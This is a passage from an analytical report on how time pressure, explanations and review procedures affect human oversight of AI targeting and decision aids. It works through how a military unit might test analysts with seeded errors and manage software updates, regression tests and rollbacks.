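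A pathology experiment provides more direct evidence on agreement. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants made estimates with AI advice, half of them under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the advice) to 1 (complete agreement), average agreement was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while confidence hardly changed. These simple averages, over 280 estimates in each condition, mix good and bad advice, so the small increase may have helped or harmed the patients.

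### More agreement with wrong advice

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked participants to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds rather than 25, and felt their workload was higher. More information about the reasons for the advice generally helped, but didn't remove the harm from the shorter deadline.

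Less accurate use could mean rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in this experiment detected fewer of the software's errors under the shorter deadline, as critics would expect. Salatino and colleagues also mention that people in the 4.5-second baggage study agreed with many incorrect recommendations. That is a reason to worry about the aid, but it doesn't show that haste was to blame unless people agreed with more incorrect recommendations at 4.5 seconds than at 9.

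*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also reports that time pressure increased over-reliance and slightly lowered accuracy. Participants who stood to lose money used the advice less well too, even though they spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice. An officer who is afraid of making a mistake may therefore handle advice badly even without a deadline.

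The evidence against the claim comes from *Split-Second Decisions*, a later preprint that used the same kind of task as Salatino and colleagues. Military cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, sometimes with AI advice that was obviously wrong. The preprint reports that the AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but that time pressure didn't add to this effect.

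The errors were obvious, which may explain the result. As in the aircraft experiment, they were probably quick to check. If a participant can see in two seconds that the AI has recommended bombing a crowd, a four-second deadline doesn't prevent her from checking. The result is good evidence that soldiers in a hurry don't obey software blindly, but weaker evidence about whether they would catch one wrong grid reference in a plausible summary.

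### Felt responsibility in Brussels

Salatino and colleagues recruited 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified, and in others it was clearly wrong. The rest were dilemmas, in which an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had a time limit of 4 or 15 seconds and made decisions with or without AI advice. They read the scenario before seeing the advice, an order that protected people from the effects of haste in the second baggage experiment.

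They attacked in 95.8 percent of the scenarios that clearly favored attacking, 1.8 percent of those that clearly favored not attacking, and 60.3 percent of the dilemmas. The paper reports a significant effect on attack rates only for the type of scenario, so it doesn't show that haste made anyone follow the AI.

The paper doesn't rule this out either, because an attack rate is a poor measure of agreement. Imagine 100 dilemmas in which the AI recommends attacking in 50 and holding back in 50. With plenty of time, people attack in 35 of the dilemmas where the AI recommends it and 25 of those where it doesn't, so they agree with the AI 60 times. In a hurry, they attack in 45 and 15, and agree with it 80 times. Both attack rates are 60 percent. The paper doesn't say how often the AI recommended an attack or how often it was wrong. The degrees of freedom in its statistics also imply that the analysis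 of attack rates covered only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

People's sense of responsibility did change. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
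| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Dilemmas, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Dilemmas, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. The AI lowered the average responsibility rating by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and people still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the deadline's effect supports the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. That goes too far, because someone with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible just because they had less time to think, regardless of their view of the advice.

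The fear described earlier, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the software, is justified only if feeling less responsible leads to worse decisions. The preprint gives some reason to doubt this, because participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong. Its overall conclusion is that time pressure alone may not predict either over-reliance or a weaker sense of moral responsibility.

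Participants' readiness to attack may be a bigger problem than the effect of deadlines. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a panel of five experienced officers chose to attack in only 20 percent of cases in the difficult scenarios. If the Brussels experiment used the same scenarios, as the matching numbers of scenarios suggest, its participants attacked about three times as often as the officers. The cadets may simply have been less cautious, which would explain the gap without time pressure or the AI.

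### Do seconds tell us about hours?

The studies differ in what they support as well as in their deadlines:

| Study | Time available | Supports | Finds no sign of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boussemart and colleagues | 5 minutes, or 90 seconds to re-plan | More use of the software | Worse decisions |
| Rieger and Manzey | 9 or 4.5 seconds | Worse decisions when advice comes first | Worse decisions when advice comes second |
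| Rieger and colleagues | 10 or 5 seconds | Worse decisions and less searching | More dependence on the aid |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | Worse use of advice, with fewer software errors detected | Protection from explanations |
| *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* | With or without time pressure | Slightly more agreement | A marked change in confidence |
| *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* | With or without time pressure | Slightly worse decisions and more agreement with wrong advice | A benefit from pressure |
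| Salatino and colleagues | 15 or 4 seconds | Lower felt responsibility | A change in attack rates |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Low or high time pressure | More agreement with wrong advice because of the AI | A further increase because of haste |

Most of the known deadlines are under half a minute, which is reasonably close to the pace of an analyst clicking through boxes on drone video. A staff that has two hours to compare three courses of action works very differently. Unlike the baggage screeners, it can divide the checks among several people, telephone the unit that sent a report, or ask the commander for another thirty minutes.

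A longer deadline doesn't necessarily reduce time pressure, which depends on how much time people have compared with how much they need. Two hours may be far too little to check a 20-page plan against 300 intelligence reports, even though four seconds may be enough to reject an absurd strike. A staff that knows it can't finish the check may not start it. Work that lasts hours also brings fatigue and interruptions, and a plan that six people have already built on is harder to throw out than a coloured frame around a suitcase. It is hard to say whether these effects outweigh the advantages of being able to consult colleagues and phone others.

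The MIT study is the only one here with deadlines in minutes, and it didn't test dangerous advice. Time pressure probably reduces checking in staff work too, since this depends only on checks taking time and people having too little of it. But the error rates in these studies almost certainly don't carry over, so the baggage experiment doesn't show that halving a staff's planning time would lower accuracy by 7 points.

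Better experiments are possible even with senior officers. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, studied 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force in 74 simulated air-defence sessions, varying time pressure and the completeness of their information. A similar experiment could give commanders software recommendations, some with errors that take several minutes to find, and shorten the time they have to decide.

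## Testing the operator and the tool together

A headquarters can run such an experiment itself, using its own analysts and its own tool. The Department of Defense manual's measures for evaluating people and tool together include how often the system performs its task correctly, how quickly it responds to users and how much work it can handle. None of these shows whether analysts are accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, and the two faults need different remedies.

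Results can also change when only the person's role changes. Singh (2025) found this in a testbed for detecting roadside bombs, where the AI's technical performance stayed the same. In at least one version, a fixed rule adjusted the team's trust in the AI after each success or bomb, so the testbed is weaker evidence of how real operators would behave.

### Three scores for the same cases

Testers have to score people alone, the tool alone, and people with the tool, all on the same cases. In an invented example, the launcher finder recommends 1,000 vehicles an hour as targets, and 100 of them are buses and lorries. Twenty analysts review the recommendations, which gives them 72 seconds for each (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). They reject 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 20 percent of the right ones. Another group judges the same vehicles without the tool and takes three minutes over each.

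| | Wrong targets approved, of 100 | Right targets lost, of 900 | Correct decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Analysts alone | 30 | 270 | 700 |
| Analysts with the tool | 40 | 180 | 780 |

The first row is only a baseline for scoring, since nobody proposes to strike without review. The review cuts the share of wrong targets on the approved list from 10 percent to about 5 (40 of 760). But the analysts rejected 240 targets to achieve this, and three-quarters of those rejections were mistakes. A vendor could correctly argue from this table that the analysts worsen a good tool's results, and an opponent could correctly reply that analysts without the tool approve fewer wrong targets.

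The best arrangement depends on the number of right targets, *k*, that a commander would give up to avoid approving one wrong one. The loss from each arrangement, counted in right targets, is then 100*k* for the tool alone, 30*k* + 270 for the analysts alone and 40*k* + 180 for the two together. The tool alone gives the smallest loss when *k* is below 3, the combination when *k* is between 3 and 9, and the analysts alone when *k* is above 9. For strikes in a town, *k* is presumably well above 9, so the analysts would do better without this tool, even though it raised their accuracy from 70 to 78 percent. The commander should choose *k* before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a value that favours the arrangement he already prefers.

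The analysts with the tool also had less time, so the table can't show whether the extra ten errors came from the tool or the shorter time. A fourth group, with the tool and three minutes per vehicle, would help separate the two effects.

### What happens in other fields

People using software often do better than people alone but worse than the software alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI performed about half a standard deviation better than people without it (g = 0.53), but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The same team's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found this pattern across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

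The second comparison rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. A military test without an AI-alone arm would follow common practice, but it couldn't show whether the reviewers add anything. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies measure outcomes ranging from speed to creative quality, and an average over all of them doesn't account for *k*, so it doesn't show that targeting officers should stop reviewing targets.

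A medical experiment more closely resembles an officer checking a tool. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy during the session from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent.

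When the AI was right in 90 percent of cases, the physicians were right in 81 percent, so their involvement made the results worse. When the AI was always wrong, they were right in 58 percent, which was better than the AI but worse than the physicians did before seeing its advice. Only 12.5 percent reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. The analysts in the table above fail the first standard on simple accuracy. They pass the second on accuracy but fail it on wrong targets, so a programme has to specify which measure it will use.

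### How many errors to seed

Testers measure how often analysts catch wrong advice by seeding errors in the tool's output and counting how many the analysts catch. If the true catch rate is *p* and there are *n* independent errors, the estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half. At that value, a margin of 10 percentage points requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 errors.

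If errors make up 5 percent of cases, an analyst has to review about 1,920 cases to see 96 errors, which takes more than 38 hours at 72 seconds per case. The other 1,824 cases give an estimate of how often analysts reject correct advice, accurate to within about 2 percentage points if they reject 20 percent of it.

Comparing two groups requires even more errors, about 356 independent ones in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 30 and 40 wrong approvals per 100. A single unit's test can therefore detect great harm from a tool, but units would have to pool their results to detect moderate harm.

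Making errors more common shortens the test. If the tool is wrong in a quarter of the cases, 384 cases are enough, and one analyst can finish them in a working day. Researchers usually do something like this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the supposed AI some credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The review cautions that figures from a simulated tool with this error rate can't be applied directly to practice.

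A high error rate can change how alert people are. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled judges who receive computer risk scores about defendants. In their models, a judge follows the software less after seeing it make more errors, and also when it flags more cases than she can handle. If analysts behave the same way, a test with many seeded errors would overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. The finding comes from theory and simulation, and it assumes that people learn of the errors. Most of the physicians didn't notice even a complete failure, so the effect could be small when feedback is slow. A programme can measure the effect by giving one group 5 percent errors and another 25 percent, and comparing their catch rates.

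In a third model, a judge follows the software more when she sees its advice on a larger share of cases. Switching the tool on and off from one vehicle to the next would therefore be a poor way to compare work with and without it. Assigning each analyst to one condition for a whole shift is better.

### A test that a unit could run

With 40 analysts, the test could go as follows:

1. Testers assemble 2,000 archived cases with established ground truth. In 100 of them the tool's recommendation is wrong. They take these errors from mistakes the tool made in earlier tests, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.
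2. They choose analysts who have finished the normal course and used the tool in routine work for some weeks, and assign half of them at random to work without it.
3. Each analyst works a twelve-hour shift, some by day and some by night, with the usual radio calls, interruptions and deadlines. Ten hours of reviewing at 72 seconds each comes to 500 cases, drawn at random from the archive and including 25 errors. Analysts without the tool will get through about 200.
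4. The software logs each decision, how long it took, the hour of the shift and whether the analyst opened the source image.
5. Testers run the same version of the tool over all 2,000 cases by itself.
6. Scorers from outside the unit and the vendor compare the decisions with the ground truth, without knowing which group made them.

The 20 analysts with the tool each make 25 decisions about wrong advice, 500 in total. Each analyst's results are likely to be correlated, because a careful analyst tends to be careful throughout. If the correlation between two of one person's results is 0.1, the 500 decisions are equivalent to about 500 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 147 independent trials. That is still more than the 96 needed. Testing a single analyst on 96 errors would show only how well that analyst does.

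Measuring the effect of tiredness requires enough errors late in the shift. If testers spread 96 errors evenly over twelve hours, only 16 fall in the last two, and a catch rate based on 16 errors could be off by about 25 percentage points. Testers who want a separate figure for the end of the shift should give every analyst more cases in those hours, without raising the proportion that contain errors.

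The analysts should know that exercises over the coming months may contain seeded errors, but not when the errors will appear. As in red-teaming, the errors carry tags that only the controllers can see, and the errors stay off live strike lists.

This design suits tools that draw boxes around vehicles. It doesn't work for tools that propose courses of action, because reviewing 1,920 plans at two hours each would take 3,840 hours. Testers of planning tools can insert several errors in each plan or make flawed plans more common, but they have to accept a less precise estimate. Twenty flawed plans give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a staff that catches nearly all of them from one that catches almost none.

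### Trust questionnaires

Asking soldiers whether they trust a tool costs much less than testing how they use it. The DoD guidebook for developmental testers lists calibrated trust, which matches the tool's reliability, among the areas to test. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes a Pentagon effort in which an Army laboratory collected measures of trust from over 80 soldiers in exercises and simulations. But *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Neither establishes what the user does with a wrong recommendation.

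Buçinca and colleagues, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), showed how far ratings and performance can diverge. Participants looked at pictures of meals and decided whether the fat content was above a given percentage. Those without help were right 46 percent of the time, those with an AI's recommendation 68 percent, and those who also saw an explanation 74 percent. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four pictures of meals it had identified as similar.

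People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5) than when it showed pictures (3.44). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with the pictures. A buyer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the display that left people less able to catch the AI's errors.

In a separate experiment, people only had to predict the AI's answer, and they trusted the pictures more (3.55 against 3.40). A rating that officers give after watching a vendor's demonstration may therefore not predict the rating they would give after using the tool. The participants were online workers who did no better than chance without help, so trained analysts might judge displays differently. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

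Trust ratings can also fall too slowly to serve as a warning. While the heart-sound AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Questionnaires are still useful after a test because they can help explain a bad result. For example, an analyst may write that she never opened the source images because they took 40 seconds to load.

### Recording one's own answer first

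If the tool's answer influences people, they might do better by committing to their own answer before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a meal and replaced it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75 percent of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others recorded their own answer first, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

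When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the three forcing groups combined. Forcing also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. However, people with no AI got 49 percent of these cases right, so forcing undid only part of the harm. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so the study can't show that recording an answer works better than a delay. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, forcing brought no gain.

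Judging first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment either. In the last block, when every AI recommendation was wrong, those who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, and those who saw the advice first were right 65 percent of the time. With only 24 people in each group, that gap isn't proof that judging first does harm. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell during the session, although those answers didn't get worse.

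*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI on decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people also tend to find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, and soldiers will probably look for ways around them. A reasonable compromise is to hide the tool's answer on a random tenth of cases. This takes less time and gives the unit a running measure of how well its analysts do without the tool.

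### Explanations and source data

Explanations, a popular remedy, can make people accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations apparently made the advice more persuasive without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

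That isn't always bad. If the same changes applied to 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, analysts would keep about 42 more right targets and approve two or three more wrong ones. A commander with a *k* of 9 would be better off. But the study's margin of error also allows for eight or nine more wrong approvals, which would leave him worse off. If the tool were right only half the time, the same shifts would be much less favorable.

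Other studies found that explanations changed how people felt more than what they decided. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8 percent accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent accurate after also seeing its explanation, yet they became more confident. The study's statistics suggest that it had only about 27 participants. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed proposed shift plans. The explanations drew attention away from the plans but did not change how much advice people accepted. An intelligence officer could likewise spend her 72 seconds reading why the software classified a vehicle as a launcher, and not look at the vehicle.

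The more favourable evidence on explanations is hard to apply to this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where it explained its advice. They treat this finding as exploratory because those studies also differed in other ways. Overall performance can also improve even when people accept more wrong advice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations made people think longer when they disagreed with the model, but it also cites evidence that explanations can hide serious errors.

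*AI Watchdog* mentions a finding that may explain the mixed results. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The pictures of similar meals fit this finding, since anyone could see that churros were not sweet potato fries. A close-up of the suspected launcher beside an image of a confirmed one would probably help for the same reason. Three paragraphs on why the tool recommends the northern route would not help unless each sentence linked to a report the officer could open in seconds.

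This is the best argument for showing source data instead of reasons. The approach still needs testing, because explanations in the Israeli targeting study made people more willing to accept the software's proposals, whether or not accepting them was wise.

### Displayed confidence and training on known failures

In *To Trust or to Think*, one group saw the AI's explanation and, when the AI was unsure, how confident it was. That group did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Even a well-calibrated confidence figure doesn't help an analyst who treats 60 and 90 percent alike. Testers can check whether analysts do this by using the logs to compare how long they spend on high-confidence and low-confidence boxes.

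*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests displaying uncertainty and training users on where a system is reliable as possible remedies, but does not test them. Training would help by showing analysts where to spend their time. Suppose that 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations occur among the 200 vehicles filmed at dusk. An analyst who knows this can spend three minutes on each of those and 45 seconds on each of the other 800. She would still average 72 seconds per vehicle, but half her time would go to the vehicles filmed at dusk.

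The operator may stop looking for errors during the day, so the test after the training should include unfamiliar errors as well as the kinds taught in the course.

### Second reviewers and limits on pace

A second reviewer can reduce either the number of wrong recommendations accepted or the number of right ones rejected, depending on whose decision is final. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 20 percent of right ones, independently of the others. Later reviewers see a case only when their vote could change the outcome.

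| Rule | Wrong targets approved, of 100 | Right targets lost, of 900 | Reviews needed | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 180 | 1,000 | 72 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 16 | 324 | 1,760 | 41 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 64 | 36 | 1,240 | 58 |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | 35 | 94 | 2,336 | 31 |

The second rule suits a commander with a high *k*, and the third suits one who mainly fears losing targets. The fourth improves on a single reviewer in both respects, but the table overstates its advantage. With the same 20 people, each review gets only 31 seconds, and shorter deadlines lowered accuracy in the baggage experiments. Two analysts who look at the same misleading yellow box may also make the same mistake, and if they always did, the second would add nothing. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision,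 and preferably not the tool's either.

Limiting the pace is the simplest remedy to calculate. If a proper check takes three minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 400 recommendations an hour. The other 600 have to wait, or the headquarters needs 30 more reviewers. About 540 of those 600 are real launchers, which may move or fire during the delay. If the headquarters has the 20 reviewers handle all 1,000 in an hour, it should at least know from its own test how effective a 72-second review is.

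### Passing, failing and trying again

The unit should write down its limits before the test. For the launcher finder they might look like this, assuming independent cases and 95 percent confidence:

| Requirement | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Analysts catch at least 80 percent of wrong advice | At least 84 of 96 errors caught |
| They reject no more than 10 percent of right advice | No more than 160 of 1,824 rejected |
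| The tool does not make them worse at spotting wrong targets | At least as many caught as by analysts alone, in results pooled across units |
| They keep up | No growing queue at the end of the shift |
| They notice a failing tool | A report within an hour when testers secretly degrade it |

A staff that catches 80 of the 96 errors (83 percent) still fails, because a staff with a true catch rate below 80 percent could get that result by luck. If the commander finds this too strict, he can pay for a longer test.

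The right fix after a failure depends on which comparison went wrong. If analysts catch the errors without the tool but miss them with it, the likely cause is the display or the order of work, and the unit can hide the box at first or put the source image beside it. If they miss the same errors without the tool, changing the display won't help much, and they need better images, more training or a more accurate tool. If the catch rate drops only late in the shift or in the busiest hour, the unit needs more reviewers, shorter shifts or a limit on the queue. If analysts reject too much good advice, the testers should review those cases before blaming anyone, since the tool may have made a run of mistakes that week.

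After any such change the unit has to test again, with errors and analysts that weren't in the first test. A second failure is a good reason to stop using the tool for target nomination and use it where *k* is low, for example to decide which images an analyst looks at first.

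## Releasing updates and watching the tool in use

By the time a unit has tested its analysts with version 4.2 of the launcher finder, the engineers are probably working on version 4.3, and the test results may not all apply to it. Repeating every test for every release would take longer than most releases stay in use, so programmes need a faster way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Engineers use an MLOps pipeline for this, a fixed series of steps that each new version goes through before and after it reaches users.

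### From new netting to a new version

Suppose the enemy starts hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, and version 4.2 of the tool misses them. No public document seems to assign every approval for a fielded American tool, so the last column of the table below is a suggestion.

| Step | What happens | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and label data | Analysts label images of the new netting, and testers withhold some | The agency that owns the images |
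| Record versions | Engineers log the data, code, settings and model file together | The programme's configuration manager |
| Train or receive a model | Engineers retrain the model, or a vendor delivers one | The programme manager |
| Run regression tests | Versions 4.2 and 4.3 process the same stored cases | Testers who don't report to the developers |
| Run it silently | Both versions process live video, but analysts see only 4.2's boxes | The official responsible for network security |
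| Release it to a few users | One group of analysts works with 4.3 | The commander who acts on their work |
| Monitor | Testers track errors, overrides and changes in the images | The programme manager, who sets the alarm limits |
| Roll back | The headquarters returns to 4.2 | The officer on watch, without asking first |

The easiest labels to collect are the boxes that analysts confirmed in their daily work. But version 4.2 drew no boxes around launchers under the new netting, and a model trained only on those labels would learn to miss them too, so analysts also have to label a random sample of the images in which version 4.2 found nothing.

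The version record has to include the settings, because the same model draws more boxes if someone lowers its confidence threshold. With that record, engineers can rebuild version 4.2 exactly. If the tool also labels each box with the version that drew it, a headquarters can later list every target that a faulty release proposed.

### An update that fixes 15 cases and breaks 25

In the regression test, version 4.2 gets 450 of 500 stored cases right and version 4.3 gets 440. The update fixed 15 cases and broke 25. The result was the same for the other 460, so McNemar's test uses only the 40 that changed. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 40 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test statistic is (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15), or 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. An exact calculation gives about 0.15. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop of two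 percentage points is not statistically significant.

This does not justify releasing the update. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 0.5, so the update may well have made the tool seriously worse. It is better to require evidence that an update does little or no harm, for instance by releasing it only if testers are 95 percent confident that it is no more than one point worse. Version 4.3 fails that rule. If it really fixes 3 percent of cases and breaks 5 percent, testers would need about 1,570 cases for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

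If testers compare each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up unnoticed. Ten updates could each lower the tool's score by half a point and still pass, leaving the tool five points worse. Testers should also compare each release with the last version that went through an operational test.

### A better average that hides a failure in snow

Someone should also look at each of the 25 broken cases, because they may have something in common. A different update could raise overall accuracy from 92 to 93 percent but lower accuracy in the 5 percent of cases with snow from 85 to 60 percent.

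| | Cases | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 500 | 425 | 300 | −125 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 8,775 | 9,000 | +225 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,200 | 9,300 | +100 |

A corps fighting in northern Norway in January would face almost only snow cases, the first row of the table. The regression test could easily miss the problem, because a random set of 500 cases would include only about 25 with snow. The tool would get about 15 of those right after the update, down from about 21. If the update had broken eight of the snow cases and fixed two, the exact p-value would again be about 0.11.

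Testers therefore need a larger set of stored cases for each condition that matters, and each set needs its own limit. With 200 snow cases, the number of correct results would fall from 170 to 120, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. The programme could then release the update elsewhere and keep the old version for snow, provided it can reliably ensure that each headquarters loads the right version.

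### Silent running, limited release and rollback

Stored cases get old, so the next step is to run the new version on live data without showing anyone its output. Suppose the old and new versions process 10,000 objects in a day and disagree about 400 of them. At 45 seconds each, analysts can judge those 400 in five hours. This is an efficient way to find differences, but it can't reveal launchers that both versions miss or show how analysts will react to the new boxes.

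A limited release does give that information, and it limits the damage if the version is bad. In the earlier example, 20 analysts reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, 100 of them wrong. An update that doubled the number of wrong recommendations would add 100 an hour if everyone received it, but only 15 if three analysts did. Those three should have their own sector, because otherwise two people could see different labels on the same vehicle and argue about which is right.

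Rolling back means restoring the old model together with its settings, prompts and data formats. Staff should rehearse this, since the old model may no longer work with a database that has changed. They also have to recheck targets the bad version added to the list, because restoring the old model does not remove them.

### Drift in the absence of answers

A tool can get worse without any update, as when the enemy changes his netting. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent, testers need about 380 cases with known answers, assuming a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. The formula is

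*n* = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92))² / 0.03².

In 380 cases, a tool with a 5 percent error rate makes about 19 errors on average, and one with an 8 percent rate makes about 30. Testers would raise the alarm at 27 errors.

If a headquarters can establish the truth in ten cases a day, collecting 380 takes 38 days. According to Stanley, American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the same length of time. If a tool had proposed that many targets at the higher error rate, it would have made about 390 extra errors before the alarm. In war, a headquarters learns the truth about many cases even later or never, and what it does learn comes mostly from places the force attacked. Testing a new batch every month would also cause false alarms. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a tool that hadn't changed would have about a 46 percent chance of setting off at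 least one in a year.

Monitoring teams therefore also watch for signs they can measure without knowing the correct answers. They can compare this week's images with the training images, count boxes per hour of video, and track how often analysts reject them. A sudden change is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has dropped, since a busy road also produces more boxes. A good decoy may change none of these measures, because it looks like the launchers the model learned from.

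A force can also test the tool on its own launchers, since it knows where they are. It can hide a few under captured netting, fly a drone over all of them every week, and check what the tool finds. These vehicles differ from the enemy's, so the results may not match the tool's accuracy in combat, but a drop from one week to the next would be an early warning.

### Authority to operate when software changes weekly

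Under the traditional American process, an authorising official reviews a system's security controls and accepts the remaining risk, often for up to three years. A major change can require another review. This doesn't work for software that changes every week, because the next version would be ready before the paperwork for the current one was finished.

Under continuous authorization, an official approves the process that produces releases instead of each individual release. A Pentagon memorandum of February 2022 requires a programme to monitor its security controls constantly, defend the system against attacks in real time, and build its software with an approved method that includes checks on the supply chain. In practice, automated scans block any release that contains a known vulnerability or an unsigned component, and a release that passes goes out without a new review. The official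 can withdraw the authorization if monitoring lapses. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new framework for cyber risk that relies more on automation and constant monitoring.

None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so a version of the launcher finder that failed in snow could pass every scan and be released the same afternoon. A programme has to add regression tests to the same pipeline if it wants a drop in accuracy to block the release too.

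Some changes also affect people, and for these a programme needs a new operational test. Each programme lists such changes itself in the monitoring plan that the Pentagon's manual requires. For the launcher finder, a reasonable list might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves every output on the stored cases unchanged | Regression tests only |
| A retrained model for the same task and display | Regression tests by condition, then a limited release |
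| A lower threshold, or a new order of boxes on the screen | Regression tests and a short trial with analysts |
| A new sensor or region | New test cases and a trial with analysts |
| A new task, such as nominating targets instead of sorting images | A full operational test |
| A different language model | New tests of every task that uses it, and a trial with users |

The third row is easy to overlook because the model itself hasn't changed. But if the tool now shows twice as many boxes, analysts have half as much time for each one.

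### Secret, disconnected and allied networks

On an ordinary commercial network, a vendor can watch its product fail and send a correction the same day, but a classified network prevents much of this. Staff with clearances have to bring in each new model through a controlled transfer. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that adding models to such networks took so much work that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily". The vendor may also never see the prompts or images that caused an error, so the headquarters needs its own people to collect failures and turn them into test cases.

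A brigade under jamming may receive no updates for weeks. Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reports that the Army is trying to supply such units through a "model armory", part of an initiative called ARIA. Even with the armory, the brigade has to store the previous version of the tool, because it can't download that version during a fight. Its error logs also reach the programme late. Its computers may not have the capacity to run two versions side by side, so it may have to skip the silent step and rely on tests done elsewhere.

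Updates are harder to manage when allies share a tool, because each country controls its own data and software approvals. A country may share a model but not the secret images used to train it, so its ally cannot retrain the model or check the training data. Each country also approves software on its own schedule, so one headquarters may use version 4.3 while its neighbour still has 4.1. If both ran a shared set of unclassified test cases after every update, they would at least see where their tools give different results. Neither NATO nor Britain seems to have published its procedure for updating such tools.

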